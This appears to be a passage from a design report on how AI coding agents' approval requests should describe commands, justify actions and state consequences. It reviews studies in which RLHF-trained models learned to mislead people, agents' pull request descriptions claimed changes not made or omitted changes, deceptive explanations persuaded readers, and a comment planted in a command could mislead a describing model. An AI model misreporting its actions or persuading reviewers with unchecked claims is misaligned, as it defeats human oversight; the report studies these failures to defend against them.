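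A parser can often detect that it has failed. Claude Code asks for approval when its parser can't fully analyse a command, and always asks about commands of more than 10,000 characters. A harness that builds descriptions from a parser should mark any part it couldn't analyse, instead of describing the rest as if it were the whole command.

### Language models that summarise the command

A language model can describe a whole pipeline in one sentence, including programs that nobody has written a template for. Its mistakes are harder to spot because they are usually as fluent as its correct descriptions.

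*RACONTEUR* reports that general-purpose models explained common commands fairly accurately but gave wrong or invented explanations of complicated or unfamiliar ones. The strongest model in its 2024 comparison was GPT-4, and current models almost certainly make fewer such mistakes. But no model can work out what a company's in-house program does from the program's name alone. *RACONTEUR* therefore finds the relevant documentation and gives it to the model with the command. If the documentation is missing or out of date, errors will tend to occur in explanations of unusual commands, which are the ones reviewers most need help with.

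A model can also take its description from the wrong place. If it has seen the user's request, it may repeat the request as though it described the command. Text inside the command can mislead it as well:

```
rm -rf reports   # list reports
```

The shell ignores everything after `#` and deletes the directory. A model might repeat the comment, and an attacker who can influence the command could add one for that purpose.

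Back-translation, which converts the command back into English, can reduce the first problem. *NeurIPS 2020 NLC2CMD Competition* (2021), a report on a contest for systems that turn English into Bash commands, suggests using it to explain a command to users who might not understand its consequences. It works best as a check if the model that writes the description is given only the command, because it then can't copy the request or the agent's assumptions. In the disk-space example, such a model should write that the command deletes every directory named `dist`. The user, who asked the agent to delete *old build output*, could then notice that the command doesn't check how old the directories are.

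The model's input must still include any script that the command calls. Given only `make clean`, the model would have to describe a harmless version of the script and a destructive one in the same way.

### Three descriptions of the disk-space command

An accurate and useful description of the disk-space command could read:

> This command permanently deletes every directory named `dist` in `/home/ana/shop`, with everything inside. There are now 14 of these (2.1 GB), including 3 under `vendor/`. The command does not consider their age or contents. The agent has not checked whether other copies of the files exist.

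The harness has to supply the working directory, the count and the sizes, because a model that reads only the command can't work them out.

Here is a description that is accurate but uninformative:

> Removes build folders.

The description "build folders" is only loosely accurate. All 14 directories have names that build tools commonly use, but calling them that also repeats the agent's assumption that they contain only build output.

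The last one is wrong:

> Deletes old build output from the project, skipping the `dist` directories.

The word "old" comes from the user's request, and "skipping" comes from misreading `-prune`. Both are mistakes that a language model could plausibly make.

| Reviewer's question | Useful description | Uninformative description | Wrong description |
|---|---|---|---|
| What exactly will run? | A search by name, then permanent deletion | Some kind of deletion | A deletion that spares `dist`, which is false |
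| What will it change? | 14 directories, 2.1 GB, 3 of them under `vendor/` | No number or location | Gives the opposite of the real targets |
| Is that what the user asked for? | Gives grounds for doubt: `vendor/`, and no check of age | Appears to be | Appears to be, even more strongly |
| Can anyone undo it? | The deletion is permanent, and nobody has checked for copies | No answer | No answer |

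The wrong description is more specific than the uninformative one and closer to the user's own words, so users might well prefer it if a designer asked which was clearer. The useful description doesn't answer the last question either. The harness would need the results of the test build and the search for copies to answer it, and turning those results into a statement of the action's combined effect is a separate task.

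### The explanation key that Claude Code removed

Claude Code used to let users press Ctrl+E to read a model-generated explanation of a command when it asked permission to run one in Bash or PowerShell (a Windows shell), according to Anthropic's list of keyboard shortcuts. The explanation also covered the command's risk, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*.

Anthropic removed the feature on 1 September 2026, in version 2.1.257, without giving a reason in its changelog. *Claude Code v2.1.252 to v2.1.258 Key Updates* (Ishikawa, 2026) lists the removal as a breaking change. The handbook's November edition still includes the instruction to press Ctrl+E, so it may lead designers looking for a current example to a feature that no longer exists. *Custom Keybindings*, the undated documentation for another agent product, WorkBuddy, lists the same key for a "permission explanation".

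Claude Code's sample request has a one-line description, such as "Run the test suite", above the command. Anthropic doesn't specify there whether the agent or a separate program writes the description. If the agent does, a mistaken assumption in the command can also appear in the description.

A user who wants to know more can select No, press Tab and type a question. Claude receives the question as the reason for the refusal and continues working. The user can add a comment to Yes in the same way, but Claude receives that comment only after the command has run, which is too late for a question such as "does this delete anything?"

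At least one Cursor user has asked for something like the removed feature. In *Add “Explain” to shell command approval (Run once / Allow / Skip)*, a post on Cursor's forum, the user asks for an explanation of each argument, the order in which chained commands run, the agent's intent and the expected outcome. The user also wants a setting that keeps explanations on for the rest of the session. A designer should keep the agent's intent separate from the description of what the command does, because the intent is a reason for running the command.

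That setting would help because reviewers request an on-demand explanation only when they already have a doubt. The disk-space command looks routine, so many reviewers would never press the key. But a paragraph on every `npm test` would be one more thing to skim. A reasonable compromise is to show the description automatically when an action deletes, overwrites, sends or pays for something, and to require a keypress for the rest.

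Claude Code now also has a feature called "You should know", which is off by default. According to Anthropic's *interactive mode*, a side agent rereads the conversation from time to time and shows a short note when it finds something the user may have missed. This differs from an explanation of a command because the side agent doesn't review each request and has no tools. It couldn't look inside `vendor/`, so it would miss the hand-edited files unless they had already come up in the conversation.

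### What experienced readers gain

A programmer can check a command directly as well as read a description of it. The most useful part of the description may be the order of operations, which the Cursor user asked for. Less experienced users in the experiments by Doane and colleagues needed help with this order, although they were writing commands rather than reading them. A description such as "finds the processes that use port 3000, then ends all of them" makes the order clear.

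*RACONTEUR* doesn't settle whether explanations improve decisions. It assumes that a security analyst can judge from a natural-language description whether a command is malicious, and a designer would want an experiment to test that assumption. The ratings in its user study don't test it, since a reader can give a high rating to a clear explanation that is wrong.

The small comparison by Hossain and colleagues is closer to an approval decision. Volunteers who saw only a description of the call did worse than those who also saw its exact arguments, so the comparison does not support replacing the call with a description, even a well-written one.

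Experts can't reliably check a generated description against its command either. Bash programmers made errors in *NL2Bash*, so a programmer making this comparison will presumably miss some errors of the same kind, especially in a long command. Many may not compare the two at all, since the developers Kumar and colleagues observed usually skipped the agent's explanations.

None of this research gives an error rate for descriptions by the models that agents use today. *NL2Bash* measured human writers, and *The Command Line GUIde* measured whether grammars could parse commands. A designer has to measure the rate on the product's own commands, and a short trial isn't enough. Suppose an expert checks *n* randomly chosen descriptions and finds no serious error. The highest error rate *p* that is still plausible, at the usual 95% level, satisfies

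(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

Even if 300 descriptions are all flawless, the true rate of serious errors could still be about 1%. For an agent that makes 50 requests a day, that would mean about one serious error every two days.

### Readers who can't check the command

Designers often assume that plain language serves non-programmers best, and Yan's experiment offers some support. People from outside the software industry, who saw only plain descriptions, approved far more of the actions that the task required than of those that went beyond it. Nobody in the experiment saw raw calls, but these people seem unlikely to have done better with them.

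That experiment covered actions that exceeded the task, though, not wrong descriptions. Virk and Liu tested marketing and sales professionals on flawed analyses and found that they did not reliably catch the flaws from prose explanations.

Readers who can't understand the command can only compare the description with what they know about the task. They will notice an error that makes the action look strange, such as a description of a payment when they asked for a summary, but they are much less likely to notice one that makes the action look more like what they asked for. The wrong description of the disk-space command is an error of the second kind, and a model that echoes the user's request will produce more of these.

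Suppose 20 of 1,000 requests are harmful, and the description leaves out the harm in 4 of them. A non-programmer who refuses whenever the description reveals a problem will stop 16 and approve 4, an unsafe approval rate of 20%. A programmer who also reads the commands might catch 2 of those 4, which would lower the rate to 10%. The non-programmer can do better only by refusing requests that sound harmless, which would also lower the legitimate approval rate. Even so, the descriptions help the non-programmer, who could hardly have told the harmful requests from the rest with the raw commands alone.

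Plain language is probably the best format for non-programmers, but their decisions can only be as good as the descriptions they read. If a description is just a model's interpretation of a command, a non-programmer's review should not be the only safeguard against an irreversible action. The harness can look up the targets, recipients and amounts itself and include them in the description. When it can't establish what an action will do, it is better to hold the action back, run it where the changes can be discarded, or ask someone who can read the command.

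### Wording

The choice of verb matters most. "Deletes", "replaces", "sends" and "pays" each name a definite effect, whereas "cleans up", "updates" and "handles" can mean almost anything. The description should then name the objects and say how many there are. For example, in September 2026 Anthropic changed Claude Code's requests to edit the data behind an artifact (a page that Claude has published) so that they show the number of documents and who can open the page.

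| Instead of | Write |
|---|---|
| Cleans up old build folders | Deletes all 14 directories named `dist` (2.1 GB), 3 of them under `vendor/` |
| Safely updates `settings.json` | Replaces all 40 lines of `settings.json` and keeps no backup |
| Shares the budget with the sales team | Gives 212 people access to `budget.xlsx`, 9 of them outside the company |
| Runs the project's clean-up task | Runs `make clean`. Not checked: what the Makefile deletes |

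Words such as "safely", "just", "simply" and "minor" reassure the reader without giving a reason. "Old", "unused" and "temporary" are riskier because they sound like facts. They belong in a description only if the harness has checked the dates or looked for other uses. Negative claims also belong only if the harness has checked them. "Source files aren't affected" is a strong claim, and a model can easily write it because the user would expect it to be true.

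For non-programmers, "folder" can replace "directory", and "can't be undone" is clearer than "irreversible". Exact file names should stay, even long ones, because the reader may recognise a name without understanding the command.

The agent should state any unknowns specifically and near the start of the description, where people who skim will see them. "This command may have unintended effects" is true of nearly every command, so readers will soon learn to ignore it. "I haven't checked whether other copies of these files exist" gives them something to find out before they answer.

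## When the agent argues for its own action

A plain-language description tells the reviewer what a command will do. If the designer also asks the agent to justify the disk-space command, the agent might write:

> You asked me to free disk space by deleting old build output. The build tools produce these `dist` directories and will recreate them the next time you build, so they are safe to remove. Deleting them will free 2.1 GB.

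Most of this rationale is true. The user did ask for this, and the command would free 2.1 GB. But the build tools can recreate only 11 of the 14 directories. The agent's false claim that they can recreate all 14 makes the deletion sound harmless.

### More approvals without better judgement

A rationale may make people more likely to approve both good and bad actions without helping them tell the two apart. In the following invented example, reviewers decide on 100 legitimate actions and 100 harmful ones.

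| Request | Legitimate actions approved | Harmful actions approved | Correct decisions out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rationale | 80 | 30 | 150 |
| Rationale that only persuades | 90 | 40 | 150 |
| Rationale that helps people judge | 90 | 20 | 170 |

Both rationales raise the approval rate for legitimate actions from 80% to 90%, but the persuasive one also raises the approval rate for unsafe actions from 30% to 40%.

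A designer who sees only the approval totals in a product's usage data can't tell whether the product uses the persuasive rationale or the helpful one. If 20 of 1,000 requests are harmful, reviewers approve 890 with the persuasive rationale, 886 with the helpful one, and 790 with none.

### Experiments with explained answers

Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which people decide whether to accept an AI system's suggested answer to a question. The participants did not judge an agent's proposed actions, so the results apply to approval requests only by analogy.

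In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues recruited 1,626 people to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive, or to answer questions from the LSAT, the entrance exam for US law schools. They chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people (84% on reviews, 65% on the LSAT). Participants with AI help saw the AI's answer and how confident it was. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted words for the reviews or a short argument by a human expert for the LSAT.

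The explanations didn't improve overall accuracy. On beer reviews, people were right 89% of the time with the confidence score alone and 88% with an explanation of the AI's choice. For beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the AI's choice led to better decisions when the AI was right and worse ones when it was wrong, and these effects offset each other in the average. On book reviews, however, the explanations helped a little even when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could easily see those mistakes themselves.

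Explanations by a newer language model had a similar effect in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). The 308 participants each answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional AI system called Theta, which was right half the time. Theta's answers came with or without a paragraph of explanation, and with or without three links to sources. The table shows how often people chose the same answer as Theta.

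| What people saw | When Theta was right | When Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

The researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, which is why people who saw only the answer agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong. Adding an explanation raised agreement with both right and wrong answers, but the rise was larger for right ones, so overall accuracy went up slightly, from 44.5% to 47.7%. That is better than pure persuasion would give. But the explanations also made people more confident in wrong answers, and the share who wanted to ask a follow-up question about a wrong answer fell from 65.3% to 27.6%.

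*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested explanations that argue for something false. In the experiment, 1,192 people rated the truth of news headlines or trivia statements, saw an AI's verdict, and could then change their rating. False verdicts on headlines misled people more when they came with a reason, and deceptive reasons were more persuasive than honest ones. Reasons that didn't logically support the verdict were less convincing. The explanations came from GPT-3, now a very old model, though the researchers kept only the better ones. The results for headlines are safer to use than those for trivia, because the researchers seem to have mislabelled at least one trivia item. They counted an explanation that an aircraft's black box is painted orange as deceptive, although it is true.

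*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports mixed results from a more recent set of experiments. In the first, 27 people solved picture puzzles in three stages. Their accuracy was 37.0% before they saw the AI's answer, 49.8% after they saw it, and 48.8% after they also saw an explanation. Their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation, even though their accuracy did not improve at that stage.

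They then gave LSAT questions to groups of 20 people, with answers from an AI that was right on six questions out of ten. People who saw only the AI's answers agreed with 62.5% of the right ones and corrected 27.5% of the wrong ones. People who also saw explanations by ChatGPT-5 agreed with 89.2% of the right answers and corrected 47.5% of the wrong ones. These explanations did improve people's judgement, although people still failed to correct more than half of the errors. A group that saw expert explanations that Bansal and colleagues had used did less well than the group that saw ChatGPT-5's. This suggests that the effect depends on the explanation as well as the task.

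### Why a good argument is weak evidence

A language model can write fluently about something it hasn't checked, so fluency is a poor sign that its claims are true. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, people rated from 1 to 7 how well each response justified its answer. Explanations of right answers averaged 5.52 and explanations of wrong answers 5.51, so people evidently couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones by how convincing the explanations sounded.

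People may also take a sensible method as proof of a correct result. In its rationale for the disk-space command, the agent proposes to find the directories that build tools produce, delete them, and let the next build recreate them. That method is sensible in any project, but whether it works in this one depends on what the 14 directories contain. The developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues made a similar mistake when they took an agent's plan as a faithful account of its work. A summary of an agent's earlier steps can also give people false confidence.

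A rationale also directs the reviewer's attention. The one above leads the reviewer to think about build tools and disk space, but gives no reason to look in `vendor/`. In a pilot study, Bansal and colleagues similarly noticed that when the AI highlighted only the positive words in a review, a reader could stop at a positive first sentence and miss a negative ending.

When an agent gives reasons for a command it proposes, any mistaken assumption behind the command will probably appear in the reasons too, even if the agent is honest. Reasons that fit the command are therefore not independent evidence that it is right.

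### Training that rewards convincing answers

Training can make this worse. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's judgements of a model's outputs, train a second model to predict those judgements, and adjust the first model to score well. If people sometimes mistake convincing wrong answers for correct ones, the training rewards those answers.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) measured this on two tasks. In one, a model answered questions about a long text and argued for its answers, and 35 people had three minutes to judge each answer. In the other, a model wrote Python programs, and 10 students had ten minutes to test each program and judge whether it was correct. The study compared the models' outputs before and after training.

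The training barely improved the models' accuracy but made their mistakes harder to catch. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% when the training signal was based on judgements of this kind of question, and from 46.7% to 70.2% when it was based on general chat preferences. For programs, where the signal was whether the program passed two simple tests, the share of wrong programs accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The judges spent about as much time on the trained models' outputs as on the others, so less effort doesn't explain these increases.

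After training, the question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the few tests the students thought of. The programs came with no rationale, so withholding one wouldn't have solved this problem. Models trained on actual correctness misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed training signal caused most of the misleading behavior.

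The models were small and are now several years old, so these figures don't show how misleading a current agent's reasons are. A more recent study, *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), suggests that people's ratings can still favor a less accurate chatbot. "Approval" in the title means how well people rated a chatbot, not permission for actions. When a simulated user pushed back, a chatbot told to put accuracy first answered correctly 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version. Yet in conversations about policy, people rated the accurate version as less respectful, less satisfying and less trustworthy. Training a model on such ratings could make it less accurate. The same could happen to an agent trained on whether users approve its requests.

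### Agents' descriptions of their own code

Agents describe real work to reviewers when they submit pull requests. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) compared the description with the code in 23,247 pull requests by five agents and flagged 406 (1.7%) as badly mismatched. It scored each pull request on whether the length of the description suited the size of the change, whether the kinds of file it mentioned had changed, and whether its wording suited the type of task.

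The score is a rough measure, so the true rate could differ a good deal from 1.7%. In a sample of 600 pull requests that the researchers labelled by hand, the score found only 55% of the mismatches, and about a quarter of the pull requests it flagged weren't clear mismatches. The measured rate varied between agents, from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot.

Gong and colleagues also classified 432 pull requests with at least a partial mismatch. In 45.4%, the agent claimed changes it hadn't made. In 22.0%, it left out significant changes, and in 18.8%, it wrote generic or unfinished text.

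Projects accepted 28.3% of the badly mismatched pull requests and 80.0% of the others. This gap doesn't necessarily mean that reviewers noticed the misleading descriptions, because they may have rejected some pull requests for being empty. More than half of the mismatched ones came from Copilot, and projects accepted only 3.4% of those. Many of the Copilot ones may have been unfinished, since Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to look out for empty diffs and for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it".

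Cursor's mismatches were mostly omissions, and projects accepted 67.7% of its badly mismatched pull requests, compared with 73.3% of its others. This is weak evidence, since the mismatched group had only 31 pull requests, but it fits the idea that reviewers notice when a described change is missing from the code more easily than when the description leaves out a change. The disk-space rationale also misleads mainly by omission, since it doesn't mention `vendor/`. A person handling an approval request may also have less chance to notice an omission than a pull request reviewer, who has the full diff and can take days to review it.

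### What a rationale can reveal

If an agent doesn't explain a good action, a reviewer may refuse it because it looks odd. Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a failing test, and the agent asks to delete `node_modules`, the folder that holds a JavaScript project's installed packages. The deletion looks destructive and unrelated to the test. If the agent explains that the installed packages don't match the versions listed in the lock file, and that it will reinstall them, the request makes sense. The reviewer can also check the explanation by comparing the installed versions with the lock file.

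A rationale can also reveal that the agent has misread its instructions. Suppose a user who is switching email programs asks an agent to "remove the old client", and the agent proposes the call `delete_record(id=4412)`. The call is precise, but the user can learn almost nothing from it. If the agent adds "You asked me to remove the old client, and Harlow Ltd hasn't ordered since 2023", the user will see that it is about to delete a customer. A misunderstanding was the most common reason for stepping in among the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed, so rationales could often help in this way.

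*Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that permission systems separate what an agent may do from what the user asked for. Rationales often mix claims about both. The user already knows what they meant by "the old client", so they can check the agent's interpretation in a second or two. To check a claim that an action is safe, they may have to inspect files, look for backups or run a build. A rationale is therefore most useful when it explains how the agent understood the instruction.

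### Verification cost

The time and effort it takes to check a reason may also explain why some experiments found that explanations helped and others found that they didn't. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they stand to gain. In simplified form, a reviewer will check if

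*p* × *H* > *C*

where *p* is how likely the reviewer thinks it is that the proposal is wrong, *H* is the harm from approving a wrong proposal, and *C* is the verification cost. This assumes that the check would reveal the problem.

A rationale can encourage a reviewer to check an action by making the check quicker, or discourage it by making the check seem unnecessary. Suppose a reviewer thinks that one deletion in 50 is wrong and that a wrong one would cause 300 minutes of extra work. By that estimate, checking saves an average of 6 minutes per deletion. If it takes 10 minutes to find the directories and look through them, the reviewer will approve without checking. If the request lists the directories and checking takes 1 minute, the reviewer will check. But if a rationale convinces the reviewer that only one such deletion in 500 is wrong, the expected saving falls to 0.6 minutes, and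 the reviewer will skip even the 1-minute check.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the effect of the effort needed to check an AI's suggestion in five experiments with 731 people, who had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit, and its accuracy was usually 80%. In some versions, it also drew its path on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so people could find the mistake by following it.

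In large mazes, which are hard to solve alone, drawing the path reduced the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted. It made no clear difference in small and medium mazes. Written directions for the same path ("left, up, right") worked no better than no explanation, because people had to trace every step themselves. When the line changed colour after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong suggestion, though only 15 people saw that version. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when each correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent, as the account predicts.

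Several of the other results fit this account.

| Task and explanation | What checking involved | Effect on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Large mazes, drawn path (Vasconcelos and colleagues) | Looking for a wall across the line | People accepted fewer |
| Large mazes, written directions (Vasconcelos and colleagues) | Tracing every step | No clear change |
| Factual questions, explanation only (*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*) | Little to check except whether the text contradicted itself | People accepted more |
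| Factual questions, sources only (*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*) | Opening a link | People accepted fewer |
| LSAT questions, explanation by ChatGPT-5 (Cohen and colleagues) | Comparing the argument with the question | People corrected more |
| Picture puzzles, explanation by a language model (Cohen and colleagues) | Matching prose to shapes | No clear change |

In the experiment with Theta, three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, followed by figures that work out to about half. People did better with these explanations than with consistent ones, presumably because they could find the error without looking anything up.

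Only Vasconcelos and colleagues deliberately varied how much effort checking took, so the table applies their account to the other experiments after the fact. The LSAT results of Bansal and colleagues don't fit that account well. Participants could also compare the argument with the question, but when the AI was wrong, they did worse with the explanation than without it. The expert arguments were at most two sentences long, which may have left too little to check. In the mazes, the drawn path always revealed the mistake, but an agent's rationale often doesn't. For example, a reviewer could check every sentence about build tools in the disk-space rationale and not think of `vendor/`.

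### How much of this comes from approval decisions

None of these experiments compared people's decisions on an agent's proposed actions with and without its reasons. Hossain and colleagues studied approval decisions, but their request formats differed in the arguments, policy, history and consequences shown, not in the agent's reasons. People made real decisions on the agents' pull requests, but only after the work was done, and nobody assigned good or bad descriptions at random.

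*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) tested approval requests with 15 language models as reviewers. The models caught 30% of attacks when they read the agent's own account, and 98% when a trusted program wrote the request from the actual call. In the second case they also refused 16% of harmless requests, mostly because of a flaw in the test material. Because the reviewers were all models, these results don't show how people would respond.

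The other evidence in this section comes from answering questions, solving puzzles or judging finished programs. In the experiments with suggested answers, the AI was wrong in 16% to 50% of cases. Harmful proposals from an agent are probably much rarer. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's users already approve more than 90% of permission requests, so a rationale can't raise that share much. The greater danger may be that it persuades the few reviewers who would have checked a request to approve it without checking.

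### Ways to present the reasons

A designer can label the rationale as the agent's own words, show facts before it, ask for reasons against the action, or give reasons only on request. None of these experiments compares all four options, but several give some idea of what to expect.

A label such as "Written by the agent, not checked" is easy to add and separates the agent's claims from facts the harness has looked up, but it probably has little effect on its own. People in the experiments with suggested answers already knew the advice came from an AI, and many followed it anyway. In the eye-tracking study by Khojah and colleagues, a label made people look at code for longer but apparently not more thoroughly.

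There is better support for showing facts first. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, people who saw only sources correctly answered 31.8% of the questions that Theta got wrong. When they also saw an explanation, this fell to 23.1%, so the explanation seems to have undone much of the benefit of the sources. That experiment did not test where the explanation appeared. In the puzzles used by Cohen and colleagues, people saw the explanation after choosing an answer, and it hardly affected their accuracy. Reviewers who have already formed a view from the facts may be similarly hard to sway, so it makes sense to put the rationale below the list of targets.

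Asking for reasons against an action can create doubt without improving decisions. Bansal and colleagues tested explanations that also highlighted the evidence for the AI's second choice. In their pilot study, these explanations misled people less when the AI was wrong, but also helped them less when it was right. They then tried adding this evidence only when the AI was unsure. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but overall accuracy didn't improve significantly. An agent's objection therefore needs to be something the reviewer can check. "Three of these directories are under `vendor/`" is useful, while "this may delete files you need" applies to almost any deletion. An agent can't raise a problem it hasn't noticed, so the harness or a separate model should look for objections too.

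If the agent gives reasons only on request, a reviewer who asks because they have doubts gets arguments for approval. In a preliminary study for *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 16 people answered questions with ChatGPT and then tried again with follow-up prompts, such as asking it to explain step by step. They kept the same answer in 44 of 47 cases, but their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8. Making people wait for an explanation may lead them to reject correct recommendations as well as wrong ones. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier study in which measures of this kind led people to accept fewer of both.

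A reasonable design is to split the rationale. The request should always show how the agent understood the instruction, because the user can check that almost immediately. The argument that the action is safe can stay behind a key, with the relevant facts shown in its place. For the disk-space command, the visible part could read:

> I took "old build output" to mean every directory named `dist`. I haven't checked how old they are or whether the build tools made them.

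This makes a weaker case for approval than the original rationale, but it shows the user which assumption to check. If the user knows that somebody edited files in `vendor/maps/dist` by hand, they are more likely to remember it after reading this than after reading that the directories are safe to remove.

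## Working out and writing the consequences

Stating the agent's assumption helps a user who remembers the hand edits under `vendor/`. A user who has forgotten them, or whose colleague made them, needs to know what would be lost. A consequence statement explains this in one or two sentences that give an action's combined effect, based on recorded or simulated facts. "Permanently deletes three folders that the build can't recreate" is most of a consequence statement, while "Runs `find` and deletes every directory named `dist`" describes the command but not the loss.

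### One action with many true descriptions

Both sentences are true, and they describe the same deletion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* gives the philosopher Donald Davidson's example of someone who flips a switch, turns on the light and alerts a burglar. In Davidson's view, these are three descriptions of one action. A description can expand to include an action's results, which the philosopher Joel Feinberg called the accordion effect. The person meant to turn on the light but not to alert the burglar. Similarly, the user and the agent both want the disk-space command to free space, and neither wants it to destroy anyone's work, but the command would do both.

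So a designer can't choose a description just by asking whether it is true. Action identification theory, from psychology, at least ranks the descriptions by level. In *The Emergence of Action*, Wegner, Vallacher and colleagues (1984) count one description as higher than another if it makes sense to say that a person does the first *by* doing the second. People prepare for guests by cleaning the house, and they clean the house by washing the floors. Low-level descriptions describe how somebody does something, and higher ones give the reason or the effect. The agent frees 2.1 GB by deleting 14 directories, and deletes them by running `find`.

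But deleting those directories also destroys the hand-edited files. The command therefore has at least two high-level descriptions, and "frees 2.1 GB" doesn't reveal the problem any better than the command itself does. The designer needs the high-level description that could change the reviewer's answer.

People who are concentrating on details may also accept a doubtful high-level description more readily. Wegner and colleagues asked 61 students to list either what they do as part of going to college, such as taking notes, or what they do as a result of it. The students then read an invented news article claiming that college improves people's sex lives, or one claiming the opposite. Those who had listed details believed the article more, whichever version they read. In a second experiment, people who drank coffee from awkward cups, which made them think about the details of drinking, were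 easier to persuade that drinking coffee was a way of seeking stimulation, or of avoiding it. They then turned their music up or down to match.

These experiments were small and concerned people's own actions, so they are only weak evidence about approval requests. Still, a reviewer who has just worked through `-prune` and `-exec` may be in a similar position when the next line reads "cleans up old build output". If the harness doesn't describe the overall effect, the reviewer has only the agent's description.

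### From predicted effects to a short list

The harness begins by collecting every effect it can predict from dry runs, test builds, lookups and its records of earlier steps. It then drops the trivial ones. For the disk-space command, the result could look like this:

| Predicted effect | Keep it? | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes 3 directories under `vendor/` (150 MB) | Yes, and put it first | Not from any copy the harness found |
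| Deletes 11 other directories (1.95 GB) | Yes, as one group | Yes, by running the build |
| Makes the next build slower | No | It happens once |
| Changes the "last modified" dates of the parent folders | No | Nobody needs to |

The size of an effect is a poor guide to whether it is trivial. The three directories under `vendor/` hold only 7% of the data, but they are the reason to refuse. The type of action is a better guide. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose agent, participants wanted no interruptions while the agent searched files but wanted to confirm before it sent an email. A harness can usually leave out the effects of actions that only read ordinary files and send nothing elsewhere.

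Some effects seem trivial at first but matter later. *From Interaction to Impact* (Zhang, Schoop and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a screenshot that contains credit card details. Taking it does no harm, but it is a security risk for as long as it stays on the phone. Anything that copies secrets or personal data should therefore stay on the list, even if the copy never leaves the device.

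### Who can undo it, and who else it affects

Zhang and colleagues held four workshops with 12 specialists to work out what kinds of impact an action in a phone app can have. Their taxonomy has 10 general categories, divided into 35 specific ones. The categories cover the effects on the user and on other people, whether repeating the action has any further effect, whether the user can check that it worked, and whether its impact comes now or later. The specialists found reversibility more complicated than the researchers had expected, and the number of grades of reversibility rose from three in the first draft to five. The table pairs each grade with wording that a harness could use.

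| Grade of reversibility | Example from Zhang and colleagues | Possible wording |
|---|---|---|
| One step | Turning on dark mode | "You can switch this back at any time" |
| Several steps | Restoring a deleted account after proving ownership | "To undo this, you must prove that the account is yours" |
| Only within a time limit | Retracting a message | "You can unsend this for 2 minutes" |
| Depends on the stage | Cancelling an order | "You can cancel until it ships, and after that you must return it" |
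| Needs outside help | Deleting an account that only customer service can restore | "Only the company's support staff can restore this" |

None of the five fits the hand-edited files well, because outside help can't restore a file that has no copy. *Revisable by Design* (2026) has a definition that does fit. Under it, an action is irreversible if nothing can compensate for it or if compensating would take too many resources. Somebody could redo the edits under `vendor/`, but only if they remembered them, and it might take days.

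The wording should explain how to recover from an action, not just grade its reversibility. When two people independently labelled the same phone actions for Zhang and colleagues, they agreed on the overall level of impact 95.0% of the time but on reversibility only 55.5% of the time. Reviewers would probably interpret a label such as "partly reversible" differently, but "you can unsend this for 2 minutes" is hard to misread.

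Undoing an action can also leave some of its effects in place or do new damage. Somebody who cancels an order may still get a confirmation email. *Can You Undo It?* (2026), which sorts agents' actions into five classes by how they can be reversed, describes a more serious case in which an agent edits a shared file and keeps a copy of the original. Restoring that copy can erase what a colleague has written since the edit. In that case, the statement "A backup exists" would be true but would mislead the reviewer.

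Reversibility doesn't measure how bad an action is, and *Can You Undo It?* treats it as separate from both severity and authorization. People usually can't unsend a thank-you email, but that rarely matters. If a harness wrote "cannot be undone" on every email, people would soon learn to ignore the phrase, so the harness should include it only when there is something to lose.

The harness should also look for other people who would lose, receive or see something. For example, a colleague may have made the edits under `vendor/` and would have to redo them if the user approved the deletion. For a message or a shared file, the statement should give the number of people who will see it, because the user can't undo that by changing their mind later.

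### Comparing the effects with the user's words

Next, the harness compares the remaining effects with the exact wording of the user's request. The test build confirmed that 11 of the directories are build output but gave no evidence that the three under `vendor/` are, so deleting those may go beyond the instruction.

"Old" is harder to check. The 11 directories match what the build produces today, so in one sense they aren't old. The user may have meant only files left over from earlier builds, though a rebuild would restore the 11 if they were deleted. A harness can't determine what the user meant, but it can show the instruction next to the effects and let the user decide.

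The finished request could read:

```
You asked:    "Free up disk space by deleting old build output."

This would:   Permanently delete 3 folders under vendor/ (150 MB) that the
              build does not recreate (A) and Git has no copy of (B).
              Also delete 11 folders (1.95 GB) that the build recreates (A).

Evidence:     A  Test build, made from the files in Git
              B  List of files that Git ignores

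Not checked:  Backups outside this computer
              Whether the shop uses the files under vendor/
```

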